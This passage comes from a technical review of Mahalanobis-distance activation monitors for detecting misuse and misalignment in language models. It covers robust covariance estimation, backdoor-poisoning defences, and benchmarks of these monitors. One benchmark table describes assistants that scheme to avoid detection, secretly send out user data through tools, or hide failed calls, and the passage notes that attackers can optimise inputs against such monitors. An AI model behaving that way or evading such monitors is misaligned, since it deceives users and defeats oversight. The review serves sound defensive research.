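Chen, Gao and Ren ask how accurate any estimator can be under Huber contamination, a model in which each example comes from the ordinary distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary one with probability ε. They measure error by the operator norm, which is the largest error in the estimated variance along any direction. Up to a constant factor, the lowest squared error that any estimator can guarantee is

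$$\max\left(\frac{d}{n},\;\varepsilon^2\right)$$

The first term is the usual error from a finite sample, and the second is the error from contamination. The second term dominates only when ε exceeds √(d/n), which is about 14% for 206,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. By this measure, a defender with that much data could protect against 1% contamination with almost no added error, given the right estimator. The sample covariance does not provide this protection, because a single bad example can make its error arbitrarily large.

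The estimator that reaches this bound uses what Chen, Gao and Ren call matrix depth. For Gaussian data with mean zero, half of the squared projections along any direction should fall below 0.455 times the variance in that direction, and half above. The estimator chooses the covariance matrix that makes this split as even as possible in the direction where it is least even. However far a bad example lies from the rest of the data, it can change each count by only one.

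A Mahalanobis detector needs a covariance estimate whose error is small relative to the variance in each direction. If the largest variance is 1, an absolute error of 0.01 is small in that direction but ten times the true value in a direction with variance 0.001. Matrix depth gives a relative bound because it is affine equivariant. Rescaling the data to variance 1 in every direction turns an absolute bound on the rescaled data into a bound relative to each direction's original variance.

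The guarantee holds if ordinary examples follow a Gaussian or a similar elliptical distribution, ε is small enough (below 20% in the Gaussian case), and n is larger than some multiple of d. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The researchers consider their estimator practical for general covariance matrices only up to about ten dimensions.

Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues dealt with the computational problem in 2016 with filtering algorithms, whose running time grows as a power of the dimension instead of exponentially. For a mean, the idea is that a small group of bad examples can move the mean a long way only if it also increases the variance in that direction. The algorithm finds the direction with the most excess variance, removes examples that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has much excess variance. For a covariance, it applies a similar test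 to products of pairs of coordinates, because under a Gaussian the covariance determines how much those products should vary.

This test needs ordinary data that is close to Gaussian, or at least has known higher moments, and a sample size that grows with d². For 4,096 dimensions, d² is about 17 million, before allowing for constants or the desired accuracy. Filtering is therefore more realistic once the defender has reduced the activations to a few dozen or a few hundred dimensions.

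### SPECTRE and poisoned training data

Research on poisoned training data gives the most direct argument that a robust covariance can be necessary. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) found that training examples planted to create a backdoor tend to show up in the covariance of the model's learned representations as unusual variance in some direction. In its image experiments, 250 corrupted training examples were enough to make a model misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger, so the group a defender has to find may be small.

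SPECTRE, a 2021 defence, makes this trace easier to detect. It robustly estimates the mean and covariance of the representations, then whitens the data, rescaling it so that the clean examples have the same variance in every direction. The poisoned examples should then show up as extra variance, and SPECTRE removes the examples that contribute most to it.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows why a robust covariance estimate matters. Whitening with the sample covariance gives the whole dataset, poison included, a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, so a search for the direction with the most variance returns an essentially random one. The paper constructs a case in which filtering after such whitening never lowers the share of poisoned examples. A Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance after whitening, so a detector that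 uses a contaminated sample covariance also scales down the variance that would reveal the poison. This is a worst case, though, and doesn't show how often ordinary contamination would have this effect.

SPECTRE had mixed results in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tested it against an attack on distilled datasets, small synthetic sets that stand in for much larger ones. It detected the poisoned examples in some tests on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) but couldn't separate them from clean ones on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals). Robust estimation helps only if the bad examples differ from the good ones in the representation the defender examines.

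### MCD in a game-playing agent

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared MCD directly with the sample covariance. They trained agents to play six Atari games, took activations from the next-to-last layer of each agent's network, and reduced them from 512 dimensions to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then fitted a separate Gaussian for each action the agent could take. Half the test states were ordinary, and the other half were anomalous screens that contained random noise, had been altered to mislead the agent, or came from a different game.

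Robust distances often did much better, even when the reference data were clean:

| Game and anomaly | Accuracy, sample covariance | Accuracy, MCD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, moderate random noise | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Breakout, screens from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Breakout, stronger adversarial change | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Enduro, weaker random noise | 50.5% | 86.7% |
| Asterix, screens from Space Invaders | 49.4% | 46.4% |

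The gains on clean data probably arose because the activations weren't Gaussian, since there was no contamination to resist. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator fits the dense centre of the data, which gives a smaller covariance and larger distances. The threshold stays the same, at a value that would flag 5% of ordinary states if the activations were Gaussian, so more states exceed it.

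The results for Enduro fit this explanation. MCD scored exactly 95.9% on five of the six kinds of anomaly, which is what a detector would score if it caught every anomaly and flagged about 8% of ordinary states. The sample covariance scored at most 99.4%, which would correspond to flagging about 1% of ordinary states. Hubert and colleagues warn that the standard cutoff for MCD distances often flags too many examples. Part of MCD's gain may therefore come from a stricter threshold, which the defender could also apply to the sample covariance. Comparing the two methods at the same false positive rate would show how much.

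Zhang and colleagues also contaminated the reference data on purpose, and report that MCD again mostly outperformed the sample covariance. The advantage was less consistent when they ran the detectors while the agent was still learning. In that setting the sample covariance used all 512 dimensions, while MCD required too much computation to run on more than 50. They suggest that the lost dimensions may explain why the sample covariance sometimes performed better.

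### Casewise and cellwise MCD

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) applies two versions of MCD to more recent problems. Casewise MCD drops whole examples, while cellwise MCD can drop a single coordinate of an example and keep the rest, which preserves more data if only a few coordinates are wrong. Both versions can fit several classes at once, with a shared pattern of correlations but separate variances for each class. A new input's score is its distance to the nearest class.

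A random projection reduces the dimension before either version is fitted. This undermines the reason for the cellwise version, because the projection spreads an error in one of an example's original coordinates across all the new ones. The example may then have no clean cells left when MCD is fitted.

They tested the method on four tasks, reading representations from separate pretrained models instead of monitoring a chat model's own activations:

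- For text written by language models, they used human and machine answers to the same questions, with 4,842 examples for each of five recent models. Casewise MCD reached an AUROC of 0.969 on GPT-5.4 and 0.951 on GPT-5.4 mini, about level with the best versions of DetectGPT, an established detector.
- For factual errors, cellwise MCD reached 0.751 without seeing any reference text. Casewise MCD reached 0.608, and the better of two existing models that did see reference text reached 0.644.
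- For watermarks, which are statistical marks hidden in generated text, accuracy was only 58% to 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Tests designed for the particular watermark reached about 71%.
- For adversarial images, the method matched or beat earlier detectors on the easier tests but did worse than the plain Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues on harder ones, such as those with 100 image classes.

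Only the image task compares robust and plain covariance, and it doesn't show a general gain. The researchers suspect that the joint covariance estimates became unstable with many dimensions and classes. They report no deliberate contamination in any of these four tasks, so the results can't show whether MCD protected the detector from bad reference data.

They did add contamination in simulations with Gaussian data, placing the outliers along the direction of least variance. With 25% bad examples, 70 dimensions and 500 examples per class, the joint casewise estimator had a relative covariance error of about 0.41, while fitting MCD to each class separately gave errors from 0.92 to 76. With 50% bad examples, the joint estimator's error rose to about 113, while the separate fits had errors near 0.57 for three of the five classes. The theory doesn't cover the 50% case because it requires a majority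 of good examples.

These simulations compare two forms of MCD and leave out the sample covariance. They also set h from the true share of bad examples, which a real defender wouldn't know. A defender who underestimates that share lets bad examples into the fit, while overestimating it means discarding good data.

### Rare but legitimate inputs

MCD tends to exclude examples that lie far from the majority, but a reference set can contain unusual examples for good reasons. In Feng and colleagues' test, including 20 Swahili conversations removed most of the false alarms. A robust estimator would probably drop those conversations, because they would be hard to distinguish from 20 planted examples, and the false alarms would return.

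Reweighting recovers ordinary examples that the first fit left out, but not a distant group like this one. A higher breakdown point doesn't help either, because the estimator achieves it by ignoring minority groups in the data. We can't tell from the activations alone whether a small cluster comes from a language, a profession or an attack.

One answer is to give each known group its own class. The multi-class version of MCD trims each class separately, so it would compare Swahili conversations only with one another. The defender has to know the groups in advance and collect enough examples of each. With 20 examples, MCD could estimate a covariance in only very few dimensions unless it relied heavily on the other classes or on regularisation.

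Zhang and colleagues recognise the same risk in their game-playing agents, where wrongly removing informative states can harm training. They fit a second detector to the states that the first one rejected, and if the two disagree, the system decides at random. On Breakout, the second detector clearly helped when the method used the sample covariance but made little difference when it used MCD. A random decision may be tolerable for one frame of a game, but it is hard to justify for a user whose language is rare in the reference set.

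A defender can also use MCD to choose examples for review instead of deleting them automatically. Hubert and colleagues plot each example's ordinary distance against its robust distance, which shows which examples are unusual only under the robust fit. If the data are clean and Gaussian, the standard cutoff selects about 5 of 200 examples, which someone can read in a few minutes. For 206,000 examples it selects about 5,150, so the defender would need to sample or group them first. After the review, the defender can fit the final covariance to every example that belongs, including the Swahili conversations.

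## The case that features and domain match matter more than the covariance estimate

A Mahalanobis detector's score depends only on the features it uses, which the developer determines by choosing a model, layer and token. If misuse and ordinary requests produce the same features, no covariance matrix can separate them, even if the reference set was carefully reviewed. On this view, developers gain more from choosing better features and collecting reference data that resembles real traffic than from improving the covariance estimate.

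The choice of features can matter a lot even when the covariance is known exactly. Suppose activations are Gaussian with 3,584 dimensions, as many as in Google's Gemma 2 9B, and a kind of misuse shifts them by ten standard deviations along one direction. The shift adds 100 to a squared distance that normally averages 3,584, with a standard deviation of 85. With the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches only about one in eight of these inputs. If it used 50 directions, including the right one, it would catch nearly all of them.

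### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that tests monitors on unfamiliar failures. Its safety training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on this set to make a guard model, a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. They then fitted one Gaussian to the guard model's final-hidden-layer activations on the safe conversations.

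If the training set has the same share of safe conversations as the matching test sets, it contains about 62,000 of them, or 17 per dimension. Most of the detectors described so far had far fewer examples for estimating a covariance of this size.

The monitor adds a weighted Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest weight that didn't reduce recall (the share of unsafe conversations caught) on familiar kinds of harm. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

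| Test set | What the assistant does | Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers disguised harmful requests | 583 | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Function calling, missing tools | Invents a tool, or hides that a call failed | 1,458 | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Function calling, hidden calls | Secretly uses tools, for example to send out user data | 1,488 | 2.8% | 8.5% |
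| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | Plans harm while reasoning about how to avoid detection | 1,006 | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of truth | 2,203 | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling | Steers the user towards self-damaging choices | 1,499 | 82.7% | 87.8% |

The published averages of 38.8% and 44.8% also include familiar unsafe conversations, of which each monitor catches about 91%. On the seven unfamiliar failures alone, average recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1%.

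The combined monitor's recall stays below 10% on both function-calling sets and on insecure code. At the same threshold it flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations, so general insensitivity doesn't explain the low recall. The failures are also not hard to recognise in the text. Feng and colleagues gave a language model a description of the insecure-code set, and it matched the description to 99.6% of a sample from that set but only 0.6% of a sample from the safety training data.

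A model's representations may lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training. Training a guard model on chat replies, for example, may do little to make it represent whether code is secure. If the activations no longer contain that information, a better covariance estimate can't recover it.

Feng and colleagues plotted the principal components of activations from a larger guard model, based on Qwen2.5-32B, to explain which failures gain most from the Mahalanobis distance. Familiar conversations fell mainly along one line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line and gained relatively little. Function-calling deception and insecure code lay furthest from it and had the largest relative gains.

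But those relative gains are measured from very low baselines. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, while recall on jailbreaks rose by 22 percentage points. A plot of the leading components also omits the low-variance directions, which a Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

Results for other model sizes also suggest that covariance error wasn't the main limit. From Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-32B, the activations grow from 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, so the same reference set gives a less accurate covariance. Yet the gain from adding the distance increased from 4.8 to 7.6 points. The Gemma results are less clear, with a gain of 6.0 points for the 9B model but only 2.6 for the 27B model. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained the 27B model with unsuitable settings.

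### Same data, different features

Feng and colleagues also compared six sets of features from the same conversations. They took activations from the original Gemma 2 9B or the guard model, and used the mean over all tokens, the maximum, or the last token alone. Five of the six gave an average recall between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%. The sixth, the guard model's last token, gave 44.8%. The guard model classifies conversations from that token's activation, so training had shaped it to separate safe from unsafe ones.

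The choice of layer can matter even more. Min and colleagues applied the same diagonal distance, with the same 200 reference examples, to every layer of each model. On Gemma-2-9B, the average AUROC for detecting backdoor triggers was 0.518 in the first third of the layers and 0.955 in the last third. The most useful layers also varied with the threat. Jailbreaks stood out most in the first few layers, prompt injections in the middle, and backdoors mostly in the later half.

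Some developers therefore keep the Mahalanobis distance but compute it on different features. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector that replaces raw activations with their projections onto refusal directions, directions in activation space linked to the model declining a request. The paper argues that these projections carry an attack-specific signal that raw activations lack. Attackers can also optimise inputs at run time against detectors that read internal states, even when the covariance estimate is accurate.

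### "Quirky" models

Mallen and colleagues created "quirky" language models to study misbehaviour with a known cause. The models are trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Johnston and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with several names for each role. They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. A good detector should flag the prompts with Bob-like names without flagging questions just because they are harder.

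The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but results varied widely by task. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC was above 0.96 for squaring numbers on both models and close to 0.5 for judging sentiment. For questions about city populations, it was 0.909 on Mistral and 0.494 on Llama. Llama had learned the faulty rule for both sentiment and populations, so the detectors missed real changes in behaviour.

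Detectors that don't use a covariance matrix mostly failed on the same tasks and layers as the Mahalanobis detector. The local outlier factor, for example, compares how crowded the area around a point is with the areas around its neighbours. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC had a correlation of 0.97 with the Mahalanobis detector's. The correlation was only 0.60 for a detector that replaced the activations with estimates of how much each part of the model affects the answer.

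This is good evidence that the features largely determine which cases are hard, but a high correlation doesn't mean the detectors perform equally well. The local outlier factor's average AUROC was 0.030 higher on Mistral and 0.021 higher on Llama. Covariance error may account for some of that gap, which is small compared with the differences between tasks.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in activation space:

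$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

S is the squared distance between the two groups' means divided by the total variance of both groups combined. No Mahalanobis detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

The main exception was a set of science questions, where the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The activations separated the two behaviours, but the reference set didn't match the test. So good features may not be enough if the reference data come from the wrong domain.

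### Pretrained vision models

The clearest evidence that a detector can fail without covariance error comes from images. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026), Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz ask why the same detector works on some pretrained vision models and fails on others. They fitted class means and one shared covariance to features of the roughly 1.28 million images in the ImageNet-1K training set, then tested whether the detector could tell ImageNet images from those in five other collections.

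Three versions of one vision transformer (ViT-B/16) differed only in their training, and each produced features with 768 dimensions. With this many images, a Gaussian calculation puts the estimated variance within about 5% of the truth in every direction. But the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% still ranged from 35.7% for the version trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1K, to 45.7% for the one trained only on ImageNet-1K, to 53.2% for the one trained only on the larger ImageNet-21k.

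Janiak and colleagues link such differences to two properties of the features:

- **Local intrinsic dimensionality** is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary within a small neighbourhood. They estimate it from the distances between each point and its 50 nearest neighbours.
- **Within-class spectral slope** measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall, from largest to smallest, when the covariance describes variation within classes. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of the eigenvalues and take its slope.

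Across models, detection was better when the product of the dimensionality and the size of the slope was lower. The researchers describe a trade-off in which data that vary in few local directions require each class to be compact for detection to work, while more local directions give unusual images more ways to stand out.

They also tried changing the features' lengths while keeping their directions:

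$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}$$

Setting β to 0 leaves the features unchanged, and 1 gives them all the same length. Across 21 models, the average false positive rate was 40.4% with β = 0, 37.6% with β = 1, and 37.2% when the researchers chose β for each model from the two properties. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) suggests why rescaling the features can help. On some models, the length of an image's features strongly affected its Mahalanobis score, so unusual images with short features could escape detection.

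The two properties don't fully explain performance. Models with a lower product perform better, but when Janiak and colleagues choose β within a model, they usually pick the value that gives the highest product. Their results also come from images sorted into 1,000 classes, so the findings may not carry over to a language model with one broad class of benign requests.

### Why the two explanations are hard to separate

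Domain mismatch depends partly on which data the covariance was fitted to. Suppose activations for ordinary code questions have a variance of 1 along some direction, but the reference set contains no code and has a variance of only 0.01 there. That direction then adds about 100 to a typical code question's squared distance, instead of about 1. A developer could call this a domain mismatch or a covariance error, and could fix it by adding code questions to the reference set and refitting.

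The 20 Swahili examples in Feng and colleagues' test changed the mean and covariance but not the features. The same ambiguity applies to Min and colleagues' finding that general instructions were a poor reference set for emails and code.

Comparing features doesn't isolate their effect either, because some features have covariance matrices that are harder to estimate than others. The guard model's last token may have done best partly because its covariance was easier to estimate, and Feng and colleagues didn't vary the covariance estimator to check. In the quirky-model tests, the reference sets were small relative to the dimension of the activations. Johnston and colleagues had to discard the directions in which the reference data had no variance before they could use one of their other detectors.

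Even the vision results depend on which covariance the detector uses. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts from the ordinary one a second distance, measured from a single Gaussian fitted to all the images regardless of class. With the same features, it lowered the false positive rate of the ImageNet-21k transformer from 53.2% to 39.8%, which is lower than the ImageNet-1K version's rate with either distance. For one version of another model, EVA02, the rate fell from 56.5% to 36.7%. The features evidently contained a useful signal that the ordinary distance didn't capture. But for a third model, DINOv2, the rate rose from 33.8% to 41.4%.

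Text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a passage's meaning, give a similar result. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Euclidean distance from the safe mean gave an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings gave 0.944. Accounting for covariance helped, but the test doesn't show how accurate the estimate had to be. The safe and toxic texts also came from different datasets, so the detector may have separated them partly by style.

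The same researchers report that a reference set of general English prompts transfers well to code and human resources, with AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.998. This seems to be weak evidence against the need for domain match, because their main detector uses nearest neighbours instead of a Mahalanobis distance. Their benchmarks also compare harmful examples from each domain with safe examples from the general collection, so a detector could score well and still flag harmless questions about code.

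To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change only the covariance estimate and keep the features and reference domain fixed. Talur and colleagues came close. They kept the features fixed, and detection still improved markedly as they used more points to estimate the covariance.

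## How many reference examples the covariance needs

Whether the reference set is large enough depends on n/d, the number of reference examples per dimension, and on how the defender will use the scores. A detector can rank inputs well with a few examples per dimension, but setting a threshold from the reference set's own scores can take hundreds.

### What a small sample does to the eigenvalues

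Suppose activations are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, so every eigenvalue of the true covariance is 1. When the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d are both large, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread over the range from $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, a result that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967. With 50 examples per dimension, the range is 0.74 to 1.30. With two per dimension, it is 0.09 to 2.91, and with 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.009 to 3.6.

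The principal directions come from the same sample as the variances, so chance variation makes the smallest variance estimates too low and the largest too high.

These errors cancel in the total variance, since the estimated eigenvalues still average 1, but not in the inverse. At two examples per dimension, the smallest eigenvalue gets a weight of 11.7 and the largest a weight of 0.34, when both should be 1. The average weight is 2, so a new benign input's squared distance is about twice what it should be. As n falls towards d, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and the average weight grows without limit.

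### Reference scores and fresh scores

The reference examples' own scores don't show this inflation, because the fit accommodates the sample's random fluctuations, as Hardin and Rocke (1999) explain in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*. For Gaussian data, the average squared distances of reference examples and of fresh inputs, which played no part in the fit, are:

$$\text{reference: } \frac{d(n-1)}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{fresh: } d\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}$$

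Both formulas assume the sample covariance is computed by dividing by n − 1, the usual convention, instead of n. In the second formula, the factor 1 + 1/n comes from error in the estimated mean. The fraction is the average factor by which the inverse of the sample covariance overstates the true inverse, and it requires n > d + 2.

The first formula holds for any data, Gaussian or not, whose sample covariance has an inverse. The average reference score is therefore the same whether the fit is good or bad, so a defender can't use it to check the estimate.

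The table is for 15 dimensions, where the true average is 15. The last column applies if the defender sets the threshold at a distance that 5% of reference examples exceed.

| Reference examples, n | Average squared distance, reference | Average squared distance, fresh | Fresh benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.3 | 99.8 | 97% |
| 30 | 14.5 | 34.6 | 77% |
| 50 | 14.7 | 22.7 | 44% |
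| 100 | 14.9 | 18.1 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 6% |

With 20 examples, the threshold for the squared distance is about 17.3, and almost every new benign input exceeds it. With 100 examples, nearly seven per dimension, the false positive rate is still almost four times the intended rate. The defender could not see this problem in the reference scores, because 5% of them lie above the threshold, as intended.

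Statisticians have also made the opposite mistake. Penny (1996), in *Appropriate Critical Values When Testing for a Single Multivariate Outlier*, showed that the cutoffs previously recommended for finding an outlier within a sample were unsuitable, and derived the correct ones. For 20 examples in 15 dimensions, the older formula gives a cutoff of about 263 at the 5% level, but the squared distance of an example used to estimate the mean and covariance cannot exceed 18.05, so the test could never find an outlier.

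Industrial quality control separates phase I, when engineers examine the data that define normal operation, from phase II, when they monitor new output (see the textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts*). A misuse detector works in phase II, so it needs a phase II threshold. The defender can get one from separate benign inputs or from the leave-one-out scores that Min and colleagues use.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

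When n is d or less, a defender who uses the pseudoinverse measures distances only within the directions that the reference set spans.

Pires and Branco (2024), in *Surprising Geometrical Properties of High-Dimension Low-Sample Size Data*, prove that the reference scores then contain no information at all. If n is at most d + 1 and the examples are in general position, meaning that none is redundant, every one of them has the same squared distance from the mean:

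$$D(x_i)^2=\frac{(n-1)^2}{n}$$

With 60 reference examples in 768 dimensions, every reference example has the same squared Mahalanobis distance, 58.0, whether it is a typical request or a very unusual one. The same thing happens with three points in a plane. Dividing out their own variances and correlations turns any triangle into an equilateral one, whose corners are all equally far from the centre. Four points in three dimensions become a regular tetrahedron, and the pattern continues in higher dimensions. The defender therefore can't use these scores to set a percentile threshold or find suspicious reference examples.

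Pires and Branco also show that the same value is an upper limit on the squared distance of any reference example, in a dataset of any size. With 5,000 Gaussian examples in 4,096 dimensions, the covariance is invertible, but no reference example can have a squared distance above 4,998, while new benign inputs average about 22,700. Even a threshold set at the highest reference score would flag nearly all new benign inputs.

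When n is well below d, the error can reverse, so that fresh benign inputs score lower than the reference examples. If activations have equal variance in all 768 directions and the defender fits a pseudoinverse to 60 examples, fresh benign inputs have an average squared distance of only about 5, compared with 58 for the reference examples. Most of a fresh input's deviation lies outside the 59 directions that the reference set spans, and the pseudoinverse gives that part zero weight. A threshold based on the reference scores would flag almost nothing. In real activations, variance differs across directions, so fresh inputs could score higher or lower than the reference examples.

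If Hua and colleagues had used a pseudoinverse instead of regularisation, misuse that shifted activations only within the 90% of directions that their 414 examples don't span would also have added nothing to the score.

### The few-shot intent experiment

Talur and colleagues' experiment shows how much a singular covariance matters in practice. They worked on chatbots that sort requests into known intents and need to recognise requests that fit none of them. They used RoBERTa, a small language model, and requests from the ROSTD dataset. The larger covariance samples included many requests that the model never saw in training. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new samples.

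| Data used to train the model | Points used for the covariance | AUROC | In-domain requests flagged when catching 95% of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples per intent | 60 | 0.850 | 38.0% |
| Five examples per intent | About 30,000 | 0.989 | 4.1% |
| Full dataset | About 30,000 | 0.998 | 0.5% |

Talur and colleagues took the last row from earlier work. With it, we can roughly attribute 0.139 of the 0.148 gap in AUROC in this experiment to better covariance data and the remaining 0.009 to better-trained features. The 60-point results also varied more between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.042 in AUROC compared with 0.014.

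Performance rose sharply up to 400 points and only modestly after that. The covariance matrix was still singular at 400 points, because they can span at most 399 of the 768 directions. The detector evidently didn't need an estimate for every direction to get most of the gain. This is probably because training a classifier concentrates the useful variation in far fewer than 768 directions, which a few hundred points are enough to cover.

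Another of their datasets, CLINC150, has 150 intents, so five examples of each give 750 points, just below the dimension. If all directions had equal variance, this would be close to the worst sample size. The sample covariance still reached an AUROC of 0.943, 0.005 below the best shrinkage estimator in the test. With 1,500 points it reached 0.961, and shrinkage no longer helped. But inflating all scores equally doesn't change AUROC, so the experiment doesn't show whether a threshold based on the 750 points' own scores would have worked.

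### Calibration size in a 15-dimensional detector

Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the detector in *Revisiting JBShield*, uses 15 features per prompt, so it can be compared with the 15-dimensional calculations. The features are cosine similarities between Llama-3-8B's activations and a refusal direction, taken at three layers and the last five tokens. RTV fits one mean and covariance to harmless prompts and another to plainly harmful ones, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage for both covariances. A prompt's score is the smaller of its Mahalanobis distances to the two groups. A high score means that the prompt resembles neither group, which the researchers expect of a jailbreak.

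They varied the number of calibration prompts per class and tested each version on 164 jailbreaks, 100 harmless prompts and 100 plainly harmful ones:

| Examples per class | Threshold | Jailbreaks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Plainly harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.03 | 79.3% | 2% | 8% |
| 20 | 5.19 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 30 | 4.80 | 97.0% | 4% | 6% |
| 50 | 4.49 | 100% | 7% | 3% |
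| 100 | 4.71 | 100% | 7% | 3% |

For every row, the researchers reset the threshold to flag 5% of the 200 test prompts that were not jailbreaks, so a poor covariance estimate couldn't raise the overall false positive rate. With 10 examples per class, fewer than the number of dimensions, the covariance estimate inflated the distances of ordinary prompts. The threshold had to more than double to keep the 5% rate, and about a fifth of the jailbreaks fell below it. Setting the threshold on fresh data prevents excess false alarms, but covariance error can still make the detector miss attacks.

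With 20 or more examples, the threshold is close to 5.0, the value that would flag 5% of inputs if the data were Gaussian in 15 dimensions and the covariance were known exactly. Without shrinkage, the average squared distance at n = 20 is 99.8, which corresponds to a distance of about 10, so Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage seems to have removed most of the inflation.

The paper concludes that RTV needs only 20 examples per class, or 40 prompts in all. But in this experiment the researchers set the threshold using 200 additional prompts, then measured false positives on those same prompts. RTV normally sets its threshold from the calibration prompts' own scores, and the experiment doesn't test how well that works with 20 per class. The detection rate also dips to 97% at 30 examples per class, which suggests that the results depend partly on which prompts were drawn. The researchers repeated the calibration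 with different prompts only at 100 per class. Over five draws, AUROC averaged 0.994 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and detection never fell below 99.4%.

### What this means for several thousand dimensions

RTV uses 20 examples per class, or 1.3 per dimension. The same ratio in 4,096 dimensions would require about 5,500 examples. But the number a defender needs depends on whether the goal is to rank inputs or to set a threshold, and it doesn't simply grow in proportion to d.

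For ranking, what matters is how far misuse scores lie above benign ones, relative to the spread of the benign scores. Suppose misuse shifts a Gaussian activation by a fixed amount. Estimating the covariance from n examples multiplies the average gap between misuse and benign scores by about n/(n − d), but it multiplies the benign spread by that factor to the power 1.5. The separation, in standard deviations, therefore shrinks by a factor of about

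$$\sqrt{1-\frac dn}$$

At two examples per dimension, the detector keeps 71% of the separation it would have with the true covariance. It keeps 89% at five per dimension, 95% at ten and 99% at 50.

Radar engineers have a similar rule. They estimate the covariance of background noise from a finite number of samples without a target, then use its inverse to bring out a target's signal. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* (2026) traces the rule to the Reed–Mallett–Brennan law, under which using about two samples per sensor loses 3 decibels, or half the signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio measures power, which is proportional to the square of the separation, so halving it leaves the same 71% of the separation. For 4,096 dimensions, the rule gives about 8,200 independent examples.

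A threshold based on reference scores requires much more, because in high dimensions even a small inflation moves many benign inputs across it. The gap between fresh and reference averages, in standard deviations of the benign scores, is about

$$\frac dn\sqrt{\frac d2}$$

With 50 reference examples per dimension, fresh benign inputs score higher on average than the reference examples by 0.05 standard deviations in 15 dimensions and 0.9 in 4,096. Suppose a defender working in 4,096 dimensions has 206,000 examples, the number in Chen and colleagues' pooled data, and sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. The detector would then flag about 9% of fresh benign inputs. Keeping the gap to a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 400 examples in 15 dimensions and 1.9 million in 4,096, because the number needed grows as the number of dimensions to the power 1.5.

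Setting the threshold on fresh inputs takes far fewer examples than estimating the covariance, because the threshold is a single number and the sample it needs doesn't depend on the dimension d. With 1,000 fresh benign inputs, a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign inputs would typically miss that rate by about 0.3 percentage points. A defender with 10,000 clean examples and 4,096 dimensions would do better to hold back 1,000 examples for the threshold than to use them all for the covariance.

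These calculations assume Gaussian activations and no shrinkage, so they are only rough guides. Real benign scores vary more widely, which makes the threshold gap less damaging. Shrinkage also lets detectors work with smaller samples, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues found with 1,000 labelled examples. In the image experiments in *MM++* (2026), reducing the reference set from 1.28 million images to 115,000 (about 150 per dimension) made a negligible difference to a 768-dimensional Mahalanobis detector. This fits the expectation that extra data eventually stops helping.

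A defender who can't collect more data can reduce the dimension d. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) varies the number of principal components kept and reports that detection with a full covariance for each class stops improving at about 128. With 128 dimensions, ten examples per dimension is only 1,280 examples.

But keeping only the leading components discards the low-variance directions, and studies disagree about how useful those are. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that they carried most of the signal. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reported the opposite for two similar image collections. The 120 directions with the most variance separated the collections, but the rest gave similar distances for both and masked the difference in the total distance, which had an AUROC of only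 0.750. A defender would have to test the reduced detector on known kinds of misuse, but those tests may not show which directions a new kind will affect.

### Tokens from the same conversation

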